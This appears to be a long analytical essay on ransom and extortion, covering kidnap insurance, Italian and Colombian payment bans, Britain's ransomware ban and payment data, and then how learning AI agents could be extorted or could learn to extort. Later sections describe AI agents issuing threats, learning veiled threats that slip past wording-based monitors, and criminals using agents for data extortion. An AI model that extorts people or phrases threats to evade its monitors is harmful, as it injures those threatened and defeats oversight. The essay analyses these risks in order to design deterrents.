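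The arrangement also has to work without courts. A one-time visitor can't punish a protector who takes the money and then kidnaps them anyway. The consultants solve this by sending a steady flow of customers to protectors who keep their word, and they can withdraw several companies at once from one who doesn't. A protector then has more to lose from a kidnapping than it could gain from the ransom.

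This is extortion too, because the group threatens the firm's staff only to be paid. Some protectors also keep other criminals away, and to that extent the fee is more like a payment for guards. One payment may buy both safety from the group itself and protection from other criminals, and the firm may not know how much of each it is getting.

Evidence from Colombia suggests that such payments replace kidnapping on a large scale. In *A Protection Model of Kidnapping*, Shortland analysed more than 35,000 kidnappings there between 1993 and 2010, by municipality. Kidnapping was extremely rare where a drug cartel or insurgent group had full control, but common where groups fought over territory and where investment suddenly increased.

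Her explanation is that people in disputed areas don't know whom to pay, how much to pay, or whether payment will protect them from a rival group. An abduction settles this, because the family has to pay whoever holds the hostage. Foreign firms that could not buy protection from groups labelled as terrorists were also victims. Other gangs sold prominent captives to the insurgents, who could get higher ransoms because they had a reputation for holding people for a long time and releasing them reliably.

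Peaceful areas might also have had fewer kidnappings because wealthy people had left, or because victims were too frightened to report them. Still, the pattern is a good reason not to measure extortion by counting kidnappings, since a municipality with none might be safe or might be one where everyone is paying to avoid them. Counting threats by AI agents would have the same problem if companies quietly paid for "access" or "priority service" to avoid trouble, because no explicit threat would appear in the records.

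### Why cyber insurance went differently

*Insurance as Crime Governance*, by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, compares kidnap insurance with ransomware insurance. RUSI brought together 25 underwriters, brokers, advisers and negotiators from the two fields, and asked how far each industry made the crime harder to commit, cheaper for the victim and less profitable for the criminal. Kidnap insurers had developed ways to do all three. Cyber insurers had not agreed on minimum security standards or how best to negotiate, and had found no reliable way to reduce ransoms, especially when attackers had stolen data as well as locking it.

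Timing explains part of this. Cyber insurance developed mainly to cover the cost of data breaches, such as customer lawsuits, and early ransomware demands were small. Shortland says in *From Somali Pirates to Ransomware* (King's College London, 2026) that insurers paid them without question so that businesses could carry on, and the ransoms kept growing. Each payment was reasonable by itself, because a company losing $200,000 a day from a closed factory would lose far more by spending two weeks bargaining down a $50,000 demand.

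The bigger obstacle is that stalling, the kidnap negotiator's main tool, hurts the victim of a ransomware attack. The Mexican kidnappers had to feed and guard their hostage, so each extra day made a low offer look better to them. A ransomware attacker spends almost nothing while the files stay locked and the victim's losses mount. Attackers will have the same advantage with any threat that software can keep up at no cost.

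Competition among cyber insurers made the problem worse, because a strict insurer would have lost customers to one that paid quickly. The market was growing fast and had no equivalent of the Lloyd's club. RUSI found that it had failed to create institutions that put the common good above each insurer's own interest. The specialists at the workshop agreed that cyber insurers could not simply copy the kidnap negotiators' methods.

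Cyber insurance did not necessarily cause the growth of ransomware. Inside Cybersecurity's *UK think tank rebuts idea that cyber insurance encourages ransomware attacks* (2024) quotes a later RUSI report that found "no compelling evidence" that insured victims are much more likely to pay. The stronger complaint is that insurers missed a chance to keep ransoms down.

They may have a different tool, though, because a company can insure itself against the consequences of refusing. Perdikakis (2026), in *Ransomware Insurance and Strategic Ransom Demand*, models a policy that pays *M*ᵣ if the victim pays the ransom and *M*_b if it refuses. If refusal would cost the victim *b* and the attacker can see the policy, the most the attacker can get is

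*b* + *M*ᵣ − *M*_b.

A company that would lose $10 million by refusing to pay a ransom will pay up to $10 million if it has no insurance. If its policy contributes $5 million towards a ransom and nothing towards other losses, the attacker can demand $15 million, and the company still pays $10 million of it. If the policy instead covers $8 million of the losses from refusing and none of the ransom, the company will pay no more than $2 million. An attacker who could get more than that for the stolen data would sell it instead.

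Kidnap insurers can't offer a policy that covers the losses from refusing to pay, because no payment makes up for a dead hostage. Kidnappers who find out about kidnap cover learn only that money is available, so insurers have to keep the cover secret. But a company whose insurance would keep it in business after refusing a ransom may gain by letting attackers know about that insurance.

The benefit weakens when attackers can't see the policy, because they then base their demands on what they guess it covers. In that case, insurance can raise ransoms if victims could otherwise have paid very little because they are short of cash. Perdikakis finds that a legal limit on cover for ransoms can help, since victims keep their cover for the losses from refusing to pay. But his model assumes that insurance doesn't affect how often attacks happen, while in Fink and Pingle's model that effect determines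 how much cover a family should buy.

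## Banning payments, and what ransomware shows

Lloyd's can expel an insurer that overpays kidnappers, but no one has that power over a frightened family or a company acting alone, so some governments have tried to stop ransoms by law.

A ban is meant to solve the same problem as the rules at Lloyd's, which is that whoever pays a ransom avoids a loss, but most of the harm from paying falls on later victims. In their study of Sardinia, Detotto and colleagues cite Brandt and Sandler's estimate that each concession leads to two or three more abductions.

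Every company might therefore support a ban and still want to break it once its own files are locked. Suppose refusing would cost a company $300,000, and the law fined payers $400,000 and caught half of them. The expected penalty for paying would be $200,000, which would cut the most a criminal could get from the company from $300,000 to $100,000 but wouldn't end the payments. A fine would do even less to deter a family willing to give up everything it owned to save a child. Italy and Colombia tried to take away the means of paying instead, much as a time lock on a vault protects a bank clerk.

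### Italy freezes the family's money

Law 82 of 15 March 1991 required Italian magistrates to freeze the assets of a kidnapping victim's family. Before then, each magistrate decided whether to do so. The law also restricted kidnap insurance.

The Calabrian mafia kidnapped Cesare Casella in January 1988, and his case gave an early indication of how freezing a family's bank accounts might work. Barbieri and Mete (2021) recount in *Kidnappings by the ’Ndrangheta* that his family paid one billion lire that August. The kidnappers called this a first instalment and later asked for as much as five billion more. A magistrate froze the relatives' bank accounts, and attempts to make a second payment failed. Casella was held for 743 days and got home only because he freed himself.

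Some families got around the freeze by borrowing from friends whose accounts the magistrates had no reason to watch, and others didn't report the kidnapping at all. The state itself had used secret funds to pay informers and go-betweens, and Barbieri and Mete think it very likely that ransom payments continued after 1991. Families whose accounts had been frozen often felt betrayed and stopped trusting the magistrate. This loss of trust is a serious problem because investigators rely on families to tell them what the kidnappers are saying.

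Kidnapping did decline in Italy, but the decline began well before the 1991 law. Barbieri and Mete count 511 kidnappings between 1974 and 1984, about 46 a year, and 102 between 1985 and 1994, about ten a year. Over the same period, gangs found they could make more money from drugs, police techniques improved and kidnappers lost prison privileges. At Luino, armed officers killed all four members of a gang before it could carry out a planned abduction. Kidnapping had also become an electoral embarrassment for a weak government. Barbieri and Mete conclude that the law by itself explains little of the decline, and the timing supports that conclusion.

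The law may have had more effect on how long kidnappings lasted. Detotto and colleagues found two extremes in Sardinia after 1991: "express" kidnappings that ended within four days, and others that lasted about 200 days on average. The law could explain both. Kidnappers who force a victim to empty a bank account at a cash machine finish before any magistrate can act, and a family that has to raise money secretly needs longer.

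The statistical evidence for this is thin. Only about 17 of the 134 Sardinian cases came after the law. In a simple comparison, the law had no significant effect on how long kidnappings lasted. Once the researchers allowed for a long-term rise in duration, a hostage taken under the law was about three times as likely to come home on any given day. But that result assumes that kidnappings would have kept getting longer without the law. The researchers also describe the law's effect on the number of express kidnappings as significant, but their estimate is practically zero, with a standard error about 70 times as large. The data leave out victims who died and kidnappings that nobody reported, so they would miss some of the evasion.

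### Colombia's ban lasts ten months

Colombia went further in January 1993. The Congreso de Colombia's *Ley 40 de 1993* (1993) required prosecutors to list the assets of a victim's close relatives, who then needed permission to sell or mortgage anything outside their ordinary business. Banks had to report unusual withdrawals and could wait up to ten days for approval. Anyone who arranged ransom insurance or helped negotiate a ransom faced one to two years in prison. A company whose managers helped pay for an employee's release could lose its government contracts.

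The law allowed one exception. Prosecutors could agree not to put a family's assets under surveillance if the family reported the kidnapping and cooperated. This was a sensible response to unreported kidnappings, but it had little time to work. That November, Colombia's constitutional court struck down the asset controls in *Sentencia No. C-542/93* (1993).

The judges held that the state could not punish people for reasonable attempts to save a life. They wrote that forbidding ransoms would be as absurd as forbidding people to die or fall ill, since nobody pays a ransom freely. They also rejected the argument that a ban would protect future victims, reasoning that the state may not use a person as a means to a general goal without that person's consent. The Andean Commission of Jurists had told the court that the hostage was in danger now, while the benefit to future victims depended on the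 law reducing kidnapping.

The court upheld the ban on ransom insurance because insurers acted for profit and could not plead necessity. Negotiators and officials could still be punished unless they also acted out of necessity. Colombian families could therefore pay, but without the insurers who keep ransoms low elsewhere. If Shortland is right about how much insurers limit ransoms, this may have been the worst combination for future victims.

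Shortland's figures for Colombia show that kidnapping continued on a large scale. They can't show whether a ban works, because the main controls were in force for only ten months.

The court's reasoning is less of an obstacle to banning ransomware payments. The judges accepted that the general interest can outweigh lesser rights such as property, and most ransomware victims stand to lose data and money, though hospitals are a difficult exception.

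### Britain's plan for ransomware

Ransomware is the closest existing case to extortion by software agents, because the attacker works remotely and can threaten many victims at once. Criminals have begun to use AI agents to steal passwords and extort companies with little human involvement, according to a Google Threat Intelligence Group report summarised in the OECD's *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks*.

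The British Home Office's *Government response to ransomware legislative proposals* (July 2025) set out three measures. Public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power stations, would be banned from paying ransoms. Other victims would have to notify the authorities before paying, so that officials could block payments that broke sanctions law. Victims would also have to report attacks. The aim was to make the covered organisations unattractive targets and leave gangs with less money for new attacks.

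In the government's consultation, 72 per cent of respondents supported the ban, and 60 per cent thought it would deter attacks on the organisations it covered. The respondents were volunteers rather than a representative sample. Some feared that attackers would instead target organisations the ban did not cover, and several wanted exceptions for the likes of schools and hospitals.

The plan then seemed to stall. In June 2026, Computer Weekly's *Ransomware bans won’t stop ransomware. Resilience might* noted that the ban was missing from the King's Speech, which lists the government's planned laws. On 3 December, the Cabinet Office's *Government to make UK hardest place in the world to conduct ransomware* (2026) promised to include the ban in a National Security Bill, but it isn't yet law.

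The revived version is weaker. Martin (2026) reports in *UK moves forward on ransomware ban, waters down reporting requirements* that the government no longer mentions victims giving notice before they pay. Only medium and large organisations will have to report attacks, first within 72 hours of discovery and again after 28 days, so officials will learn of many payments too late to stop them.

The government also won't publish a full list of the infrastructure companies the ban covers. Martin asked how the ban could deter attackers who can't tell whether a victim is allowed to pay, and a spokesperson did not respond. The objection is fair for private infrastructure companies but weaker for hospitals and councils, which any attacker can recognise. Secrecy may have a small advantage, since attackers can't use the list to find companies that are still allowed to pay.

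The Cabinet Office calls the British ban the "first-of-its-kind". North Carolina barred state and local public bodies from paying in 2021, and Florida did the same in 2022, though the British ban would also cover private infrastructure. A fall in payments by public bodies in those two states would not by itself show that their bans worked, because payments have also fallen among victims not covered by any ban. A useful study would compare those public bodies with similar ones in states without a ban, and would count attacks as well as payments.

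Refusing to pay could do serious harm when the victim is a hospital. TechRepublic's *UK Plan to Ban Ransomware Payments Moves Forward* cites the attack on Synnovis, after which a delayed blood test contributed to a patient's death. The case shows how much harm an attack on health care can do, but it doesn't show that paying would have prevented the death. Negotiators at the security company Sygnia warned that some attackers might respond to a ban with more aggressive or personal threats.

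### How many victims still pay

Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* reports figures from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. The share of victims who paid fell from 78.9 per cent in 2022 to 72.2 per cent in 2023, 63.8 per cent in 2024 and 28.8 per cent in 2025. The number of attacks that gangs claimed rose by 50 per cent in 2025. The median payment rose by 368 per cent to nearly $60,000, which implies a median of about $13,000 the year before.

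Coveware, which helps organisations respond to attacks, reports in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* that the share of its clients who paid reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026. When attackers had stolen data without encrypting it, 15 per cent paid. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) surveyed 2,158 technology managers at organisations that had been attacked, and found that 48 per cent of those whose data was encrypted had paid.

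| Source | Victims counted | Share who paid | Median payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | Victims estimated from traced payments and attack data | 28.8% | Nearly $60,000 |
| Coveware, second quarter of 2026 | Its own clients | Record low; 15% if data was only stolen | $150,000 |
| Sophos, 2026 | Surveyed organisations with encrypted data | 48% | $769,000 |

Much of the gap between Chainalysis and Sophos may come from which victims each one counts. Attackers encrypted data in 56 per cent of the attacks in the Sophos survey. If 48 per cent of those victims paid, then about 27 per cent of all the organisations attacked paid, which is close to the Chainalysis figure. The share would be somewhat higher if any organisations whose data was not encrypted paid to keep stolen data private.

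The trends are harder to reconcile. Sophos found that about half of victims with encrypted data had paid over the past four years, without the sharp fall that Chainalysis reports. Sophos's smallest category is organisations with 100 to 250 employees, but tracing payments can pick up much smaller victims, so small firms may have stopped paying while larger ones carried on. Coveware's clients have professional advice, which probably makes them less willing to pay than the average victim. The evidence for a real fall is good, but a drop of more than half in one year deserves caution.

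Averages can be misleading here too. In Coveware's data, the average payment nearly tripled in one quarter to $1.88 million, while the median halved. A few law firms had paid very large sums to a group called Silent Ransom, which had stolen confidential legal records.

### Why attacks rose while payments fell

One explanation is the low cost of making a threat. Chainalysis estimates that gangs received $820 million in 2025, compared with $892 million in 2024. Claimed attacks rose by half, so income per claimed attack fell by about 39 per cent. Chainalysis expects later discoveries to raise the 2025 total, perhaps to more than $900 million, which would make the fall about a third. A fall of either size would ruin a business that had been barely covering its costs, but it need not stop one that spends almost nothing on each threat. The cheapest threats break even when one victim in a thousand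 pays, and a payment rate of 28.8 per cent is far above that.

Some attacks still take a lot of human effort. Members of Silent Ransom phoned employees posing as technical support, and some walked into law offices and talked staff into giving them access to computers. Refusals to pay should discourage these attacks sooner than attacks that take little effort, because each failure wastes time and exposes someone to arrest. If AI agents take over the phone calls, refusals will discourage these attacks less.

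But the rise in claimed attacks may not mean that gangs are attacking more often. Gangs commonly publish the names of victims who refuse to pay, so the list can grow simply because more victims refuse. Suppose there are 1,000 attacks a year and gangs name only the victims who refuse. If the share who pay falls from 60 to 40 per cent, the number of named victims rises by half, from 400 to 600. Gangs can also invent victims to build a reputation, and new gangs have the most reason to do so. Computing reports that the market has split into as many as 85 active groups.

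That fragmentation could also have caused a real increase in attacks, unrelated to the payment rate. Police action against large gangs may have scattered their members into smaller groups that attack many small firms instead of a few large ones. Attackers may also be slow to adjust. A gang that has already bought its tools and trained its members may keep working through a bad year, and the number of attacks might fall later.

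Victims have had good reasons to stop paying even where paying is legal. In the Sophos survey, organisations whose data had been encrypted used backups to recover in 66 per cent of cases, up 12 percentage points in a year.

Stolen data is different, because a backup can't make it secret again. A victim who pays has to trust the criminal's promise to delete it. When police took down the LockBit gang in February 2024, they found it had kept data it had promised to delete. In June 2026 someone reportedly paid criminals to delete data stolen from the software company Klue, but a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it. Coveware says such cases have made victims doubt that paying is worth it. Victims who expect the attacker to keep the data anyway have a reason to refuse even without a ban.

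This makes the rise in the median payment harder to explain. Computing suggests that victims paid more in the hope of persuading criminals to delete the data, but that would be odd if victims trusted criminals less. A simpler possibility is that many victims who would have made small payments refused, which raises the median even if nobody else pays more. If five victims pay $5,000, $10,000, $13,000, $60,000 and $200,000, the median is $13,000. If the first three refuse instead, the median rises to $130,000.

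A partial ban would probably deter attacks on the organisations it covers more than attacks in general. Sophos found that 72 per cent of state and local government bodies with encrypted data paid, the highest share of any sector, so obeying a ban would greatly change their behaviour. If such bodies make up a fifth of an attacker's victims and 42 per cent of the rest pay, the overall payment rate is 48 per cent. If every public body refused, the rate would fall to about 34 per cent, which is still high enough to make an inexpensive attack profitable. Only attackers who choose their victims would then have a reason to avoid public bodies.

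Britain's reporting rule could help settle some of this, because it would count victims whether or not they pay and whether or not a gang names them. But if reporting and the ban begin together, nobody will have a comparable count from before the ban. Starting the reports a year earlier would let researchers see whether, after the ban, attacks on public bodies fell and attacks on companies that could still pay rose.

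## Whether a trained agent can keep to a policy of refusal

Many ransomware victims now refuse to pay, but governments that promise to refuse hostage-takers' demands often give in once someone is in danger. A developer could train an AI agent to refuse more consistently than a frightened official would. But if the agent keeps learning after deployment, each refusal that brings punishment lowers its reward, and training will tend to make it refuse less often.

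### Extortion without a threat

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described how a manipulator could extort a learning agent without making a demand, which he calls implicit extortion. Suppose an agent decides when to change a company's product, and a rival wants the product to stay the same. Whenever the agent makes a change, the rival runs a smear campaign. The agent's reward falls, and training makes further changes less likely. The agent may be unable to tell the campaign from real customer annoyance, so it just learns that changes go badly. Bob learned to cooperate with Alice's extortionate rule in much the same way. However, Alice only withheld cooperation, while the rival causes separate harm.

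Punishing every refusal can cost the manipulator little overall, even when each punishment is expensive. In Christiano's example, a manipulator demands $100 at a time and spends $500 to cause $150 of damage whenever the agent doesn't pay. Once the agent has learned to pay, it refuses only when it explores, or tries an unusual action to see what happens. If it explores one time in ten, the manipulator collects $900 and spends $500 over ten demands. If it explores one time in a hundred, the manipulator collects $9,900 over a hundred demands and still spends $500.

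The early stage costs the manipulator more, because an untrained agent rarely pays. To avoid this, the manipulator can start with bribes. It might give the agent $20 every time the agent sends $10, wait until sending money has become a habit, and then slowly replace the bribe with punishment for not paying. Avoiding a loss reinforces the habit just as well as receiving a reward does.

An agent that builds a model of the world and plans with it has the same weakness, since it would learn that not paying causes damage and plan to pay. An organisation has it too if it drops whatever has "always gone badly" without asking why. People have some protection because they get angry and can think about where paying will lead, but only if they notice what is happening.

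### Which learners see the benefit of refusing

Suppose an agent that refuses a demand loses 5 points now, even after counting the payment it avoids, but prevents ten later demands of 1 point each, one per round. Refusing leaves it 5 points better off overall. Whether a learner can discover this depends on how much of the future its reward includes.

| What the learner counts | Value of the demands prevented | Apparent gain from refusing |
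|---|---|---|
| The current round only | 0 | −5 |
| The next three rounds as well | 3 | −2 |
| All ten later rounds, each worth 20% less than the one before | 3.57 | −1.43 |
| All ten later rounds, each worth 10% less than the one before | 5.86 | +0.86 |
| All ten later rounds in full | 10 | +5 |

A learner that discounts each round by more than about 13 per cent will pay. Even an agent that is patient within a conversation can miss the benefit of refusing if its reward covers only that conversation and the next demand arrives in another. Credit assignment is the task of linking a result to the action that caused it. Christiano argues that an ordinary reinforcement learner can't do this here, because the harm from looking like someone who pays takes longer to arrive than the learner takes to change its policy.

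Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested a similar trade-off without threats. Their agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so cooperating lost it half a point immediately and gained it a full point in the next round. Agents that learned only from immediate reward almost always defected. The researchers then ran many such learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst-scoring fifth with copies of the best-scoring fifth. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each learner still updated only on its immediate reward, because selection favoured learners that were benefiting from their own earlier cooperation.

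Cooperation mostly disappeared again when the researchers kept moving learners between copies of the game, so that one learner's sacrifice benefited the next. Refusing a threat often has the same problem, because the benefits may go mainly to other copies of the agent or to other customers. A developer who wants refusal to survive training would need to count those benefits too.

Krueger and colleagues regarded the far-sighted behaviour as a failure. They worried that systems such as news recommenders could improve their accuracy by changing their users' interests. The same worry applies here, because an agent far-sighted enough to see why it should refuse may also see that it could gain from extortion.

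Even a patient agent may not learn to refuse. In the example above, a single refusal ended the demands, but suppose Alice keeps threatening Bob until he pays less than a third of the time, when threats stop being profitable. If he refuses a share *f* of her demands and she always presses the button when he does, each demand costs him $1,000 + $9,000*f* on average. That is $1,900 if he refuses one in ten, $5,500 if he refuses half, and $7,000 just before the threats stop. A learner that improves by small steps will return to paying, because each step towards refusal increases its losses. Only a method that compares consistent refusal with consistent payment would learn to refuse, since refusing every time is better than paying every time.

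### Whether extortioners have the same weakness

One reader replied to Christiano that extortion takes patience too. Punishing others sets a manipulator back at first and benefits it only later, so a learner too short-sighted to resist extortion should also be too short-sighted to practise it. Christiano answered that other kinds of agents would be around, including people, AI systems trained to imitate people, and learners whose overseers reward them for extortion. The reader then worried that power would shift towards whoever could plan ahead, which would be dangerous if the only AI systems we could make safe were short-sighted. Christiano accepted that this could happen but thought it had little to do with extortion in particular. He expects implicit extortion to add to conflict between agents without threatening humanity's survival.

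The experiments on opponent shaping partly support both views. Shapers succeeded when their reward covered several of the opponent's updates, so patience mattered, but nothing ensured that the opponent was equally patient. Short-sighted learners can also learn extortion if their targets already pay, because the first threat then brings an immediate reward.

Developers could instead build resistance into the reward. Christiano agreed that a learner could acquire something like vindictiveness this way, although much of it would then come from the reward function. Some evidence suggests that people's resistance has a similar source. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* reanalyses an experiment in which people unknowingly played against extortionate and generous programs, and casts doubt on whether selfish learning fully explains how people adapted. An agent rewarded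 for equal outcomes as well as for its own score might resist extortion that a selfish learner would give in to.

Another reader proposed a simple test in which one agent can make both players lose 100 points, and the other can give up 10 points so that the first agent gains 100. The test would give the first agent a separate power to harm, which the prisoner's dilemma lacks.

### A stubborn target can teach an extortioner

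Press and Dyson fixed the extortioner's strategy and let the target adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, did the reverse. They looked for fixed strategies that always lower an extortioner's score as its extortion factor rises, and called these "unbending". Their results come from mathematics and simulation, not experiments with people or language models.

Some generous strategies are unbending. Suppose Bob uses one that keeps his score twice as far below 3 points, the score for mutual cooperation, as Alice's is. Alice's rule keeps her surplus over 1 point at χ times his. Only one pair of scores satisfies both rules, and in it Alice gets (4χ − 1)/(2χ − 1) points.

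| Alice's extortion factor, χ | Alice's score if Bob always cooperates | Alice's score if Bob is unbending | Bob's score if he is unbending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 3.50 | 2.33 | 1.67 |
| 3 | 3.73 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
| 10 | 4.13 | 2.05 | 1.11 |

Alice gains by demanding more from a Bob who always cooperates, but loses by doing so if he is unbending. If she adjusts her factor to raise her score against an unbending Bob, she will end up offering an equal split. While she is learning this, Bob scores less than he would by giving in. At a factor of 3, he gets 1.40 points per round instead of 1.91.

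An automated search for strong strategies also produced an unbending one. It always cooperates after mutual cooperation, about half the time after the other player exploits it, and 12 per cent of the time after mutual defection. An extortioner with a factor of 2 scores 2 points against it, and it scores 1.5. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), this strategy's long-run share of a simulated population stayed almost constant as extortioners became greedier.

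Unbending strategies don't always teach cooperation to opponents that can change more than their extortion factor. Chen and Fu also studied learners that could choose how often to cooperate after the other player's cooperation and after its defection. Generous unbending strategies always led these learners to return cooperation, but with some other unbending strategies the result depended on where the learner began. In one example, cooperating costs 1 point and gives the other player 4. Against one of these other strategies, a learner that started by never forgiving a defection and returning cooperation less than one time in seven drifted into constant defection. It ended up with about 2.2 points per round, although returning cooperation every time would have given it 3.

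A larger problem is that the refuser may also be learning. When Chen and Fu let both sides adapt, unbending players could still enforce fairness even if they learned quickly, as long as they stayed partly unbending. A developer would have to guarantee that a trained agent does too, because a selfish learner in Bob's place gains half a point per round by giving in to Alice's extortion at a factor of 3.

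Refusal can also train Alice to stop pressing her button, but each lesson costs Bob $10,000. She would have much less reason to learn if pressing it were free. Chen and Fu add that players may fail to recognise extortion by a stranger, or may stop resisting when the other side has more power.

### Choosing a policy instead of an act

Some decision theorists argue that a rational agent that chose policies rather than single acts would refuse without anyone fixing its behaviour. Soares and Fallenstein (2015) call this way of choosing "policy selection" in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*.

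*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes a blackmailer with information that would cost her and her victim $1 million each if it came out. She can start a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within a day, and she can't stop the program once it is running. She predicts the victim perfectly and starts the program only if she foresees payment. An agent that considers only what its act will cause pays $1,000 to save $1 million, so she can safely target it. She doesn't blackmail an agent that would refuse even after receiving the demand, because she foresees that it wouldn't pay.

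The argument allows for a small error rate. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment from 0.09 per cent of refusers, a refuser loses $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer loses. At 0.11 per cent, the refuser loses $1,100 on average and should pay. In general, refusing is the better policy if a refuser's chance of suffering the harm is smaller than the demand divided by the harm. For Bob, the limit is 10 per cent.

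That condition is hard to meet when threateners never learn that the target refuses. A program that sends the same demand to thousands of addresses doesn't predict how each recipient will respond, and an agent that no longer learns won't stop making threats because earlier ones failed. Suppose a fifth of Bob's threateners are like this and always carry out their threats. Refusing then costs him $2,000 on average for every $1,000 he would have paid, so paying is cheaper.

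The theory is also controversial. Once the letter has arrived, refusing costs $999,000 more than paying, and it is hard to see why an agent should accept that loss for the sake of a prediction that has already gone wrong. *On Functional Decision Theory*, by someone who refereed the paper for a philosophy journal, rejects the theory.

An agent may not need the theory to refuse. DiGiovanni, in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023), points out that an agent that judges each act by what it causes can still see the value of binding itself in advance. DiGiovanni also notes that some reinforcement learning algorithms favour choosing act by act even in problems where choosing a policy would give better results. Reinforcement learning does produce a policy, but ordinary training treats the supply of threats as fixed.

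### Telling a threat from an offer

A policy of refusing threats is dangerous if the agent also refuses ordinary business. One of Christiano's readers asked how an agent should classify "pay me $60 or I'll put a lock on your storage unit". Christiano suggested asking whether other people's expectation that you will pay helps or hurts you. It helps you when it leads a storage company to rent you a unit, which is trade, and hurts you when it leads a gang to demand protection money, which is extortion.

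The reader also argued that learning to pay is no different from learning to carry an umbrella. Christiano replied that a threatener acts because it expects you to respond, whereas it rains whether or not people carry umbrellas.

This test is useful when the agent knows why something is happening, but implicit extortion hides the reason. An agent that sees complaints after every product change doesn't know whether they would stop if it ignored them. If it ignored every unexplained loss to protect itself from extortion, it would also ignore its real customers.

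### Racing to commit

If Bob gains by committing to refuse no matter what Alice does, Alice may likewise gain by committing to punish refusal no matter what Bob has committed to. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who care only about consequences want to commit as early as possible, and may therefore commit before they have thought enough. He calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and cowards, because they give in to credible threats. Being first in this race depends less on when an agent commits than on whether it commits before learning what the other side has committed to.

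In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but they define bullying slightly differently. If they later have 100 units to divide, and one considers 60 its fair share while the other considers 50 its fair share, each sees the other's claim as bullying. They end up at war even though neither set out to exploit anyone.

Kokotajlo thinks people seldom get into such fights partly because they can't bind themselves on a whim, while a program may only need to change its code. A friend of his used to threaten, as a toddler, to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and it was lucky that she couldn't make the threat binding. He isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

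Agents that choose their policies wisely can still end up in conflict. DiGiovanni explains that if two agents both ignore each other's demands to avoid being exploited, they are again playing a game of Chicken in which each chooses without seeing the other's move. A commitment to fair terms works if the other side adjusts to it. But an agent that commits this way has deliberately refused to adjust, and it can't assume that the other side won't do the same. DiGiovanni still expects capable agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases.

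### Being easy to predict

A target that never pays wants everyone to know it. *Factors of extortion scenarios* notes that when only one side can predict the other, the worse predictor may have the advantage. Suppose an AI system can foresee exactly what a person will do, while the person can't see into the system at all. If the person firmly decides to refuse, the system foresees this and has no reason to make a threat. The system can't use a commitment of its own in the same way, because the person can't check it.

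Making a strategy visible can also help the player who makes threats. In the experiment by D'Arcangelo and colleagues, some players chose how often to cooperate. Those who used extortionate strategies won more cooperation when their partners could see the strategy rather than only the outcomes. This held only if the extortioners cooperated more than 75 per cent of the time in one version of the game and more than 50 per cent in another. Visibility probably helped because it made the extortioner's promise believable as well as the threat.

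Publishing an agent's code could therefore discourage threats if the agent always refuses. But if it makes exceptions, threateners can run copies of it until they find a threat that makes it pay.

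## Which deterrent designs would reduce AI threats

Making a target refuse is only one way to stop threats from paying. A threatener that demands *D* from many targets earns, on average,

*rD* − (1 − *r*)*k* − *c* − *qX*

per threat. Here *r* is the compliance rate, *k* the cost of carrying out a threat after a refusal, *c* the cost of making one, *q* the chance of capture and *X* the penalty. Training choices, legal liability, better protection and joint negotiation each change one or more of these quantities. Surrogate goals leave the threatener's profit alone and try to make the threatened harm harmless.

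Experiments on AI systems provide evidence mainly about training choices and surrogate goals. The arguments below for liability, protection and joint negotiation are inferences from kidnapping and ransomware.

### Training agents not to threaten

An agent learns the compliance rate from the opponents it meets in training. Suppose Alice is an agent in training that can demand $1,000 and spends $500 whenever it carries out a threat. If some of its practice targets always pay and the rest never do, threats lose money on average once more than two thirds never pay. But the targets that never pay deter Alice only if it can't tell the two kinds apart. Otherwise it will learn to threaten only those that pay, much as the best strategies in the tournament of 204 exploited only weak opponents.

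The experiments by Weis and colleagues are a reason to train agents against a mixture of learners and random fixed strategies rather than a single frozen model. The mixture needed only standard training methods, so a developer could easily copy it. The evidence that the random opponents were essential is a little weaker than it looks, because the comparison without them also left out the preliminary training on games between such opponents. An agent trained this way might still learn to threaten if it had a button like Alice's, which has no counterpart in the prisoner's dilemma.

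A developer can also withhold reward for money the agent brought in through a threat, if a monitor detects it, and might subtract a penalty as well. But monitors will detect some threats more easily than others. For example, "Pay or I publish your records" is easier to recognise than "It would be a shame if those records got out."

Suppose a monitor detects 90 per cent of explicit threats and 10 per cent of veiled ones. Explicit threats persuade 80 per cent of targets and veiled ones 60 per cent. The agent's average reward per threat would then be:

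| Training rule | Explicit threat | Veiled threat |
|---|---|---|
| No monitoring | $700 | $400 |
| Detected threats earn nothing | −$20 | $340 |
| Detected threats also cost $1,000 | −$920 | $240 |

Without monitoring, training favours explicit threats. Under either of the other rules it favours veiled ones, so recorded threats may fall almost to zero while extortion continues. The penalty would have to exceed $3,400 to make veiled threats unprofitable. At that level, if the monitor mistook 5 per cent of honest warnings for threats, each warning would cost the agent $170 on average, and the agent might stop telling customers that it will cancel their service if they don't pay the bill.

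These figures are invented, but agents have an incentive to disguise threats whenever detection depends on wording. Christiano's implicit extortion needs no words. A better monitor would therefore also check what an agent does after a refusal, including whether it spends resources on harming the people who refused.

Teaching an agent why threats are wrong, as Anthropic did, may help where penalties fail. But Anthropic was not also rewarding the agent for successful threats, and developers' precautions do not affect agents that criminals train themselves.

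### Making operators liable

In the United States, kidnapping for ransom declined once arrest became almost certain, although families kept paying. For AI agents, the equivalent of capture is tracing a threat to the person or company running the agent, which raises *q*, and holding them liable for it, which raises *X*.

The operator of the agent that attacked the matplotlib maintainer came forward only anonymously. A registration system could give each agent a signed identifier, and hosting companies could keep records linking it to the customer who operates the agent. Courts could then hold that operator liable even if the agent made the threat without being told to. The operator would have a reason to supervise the agent and could shut down every copy.

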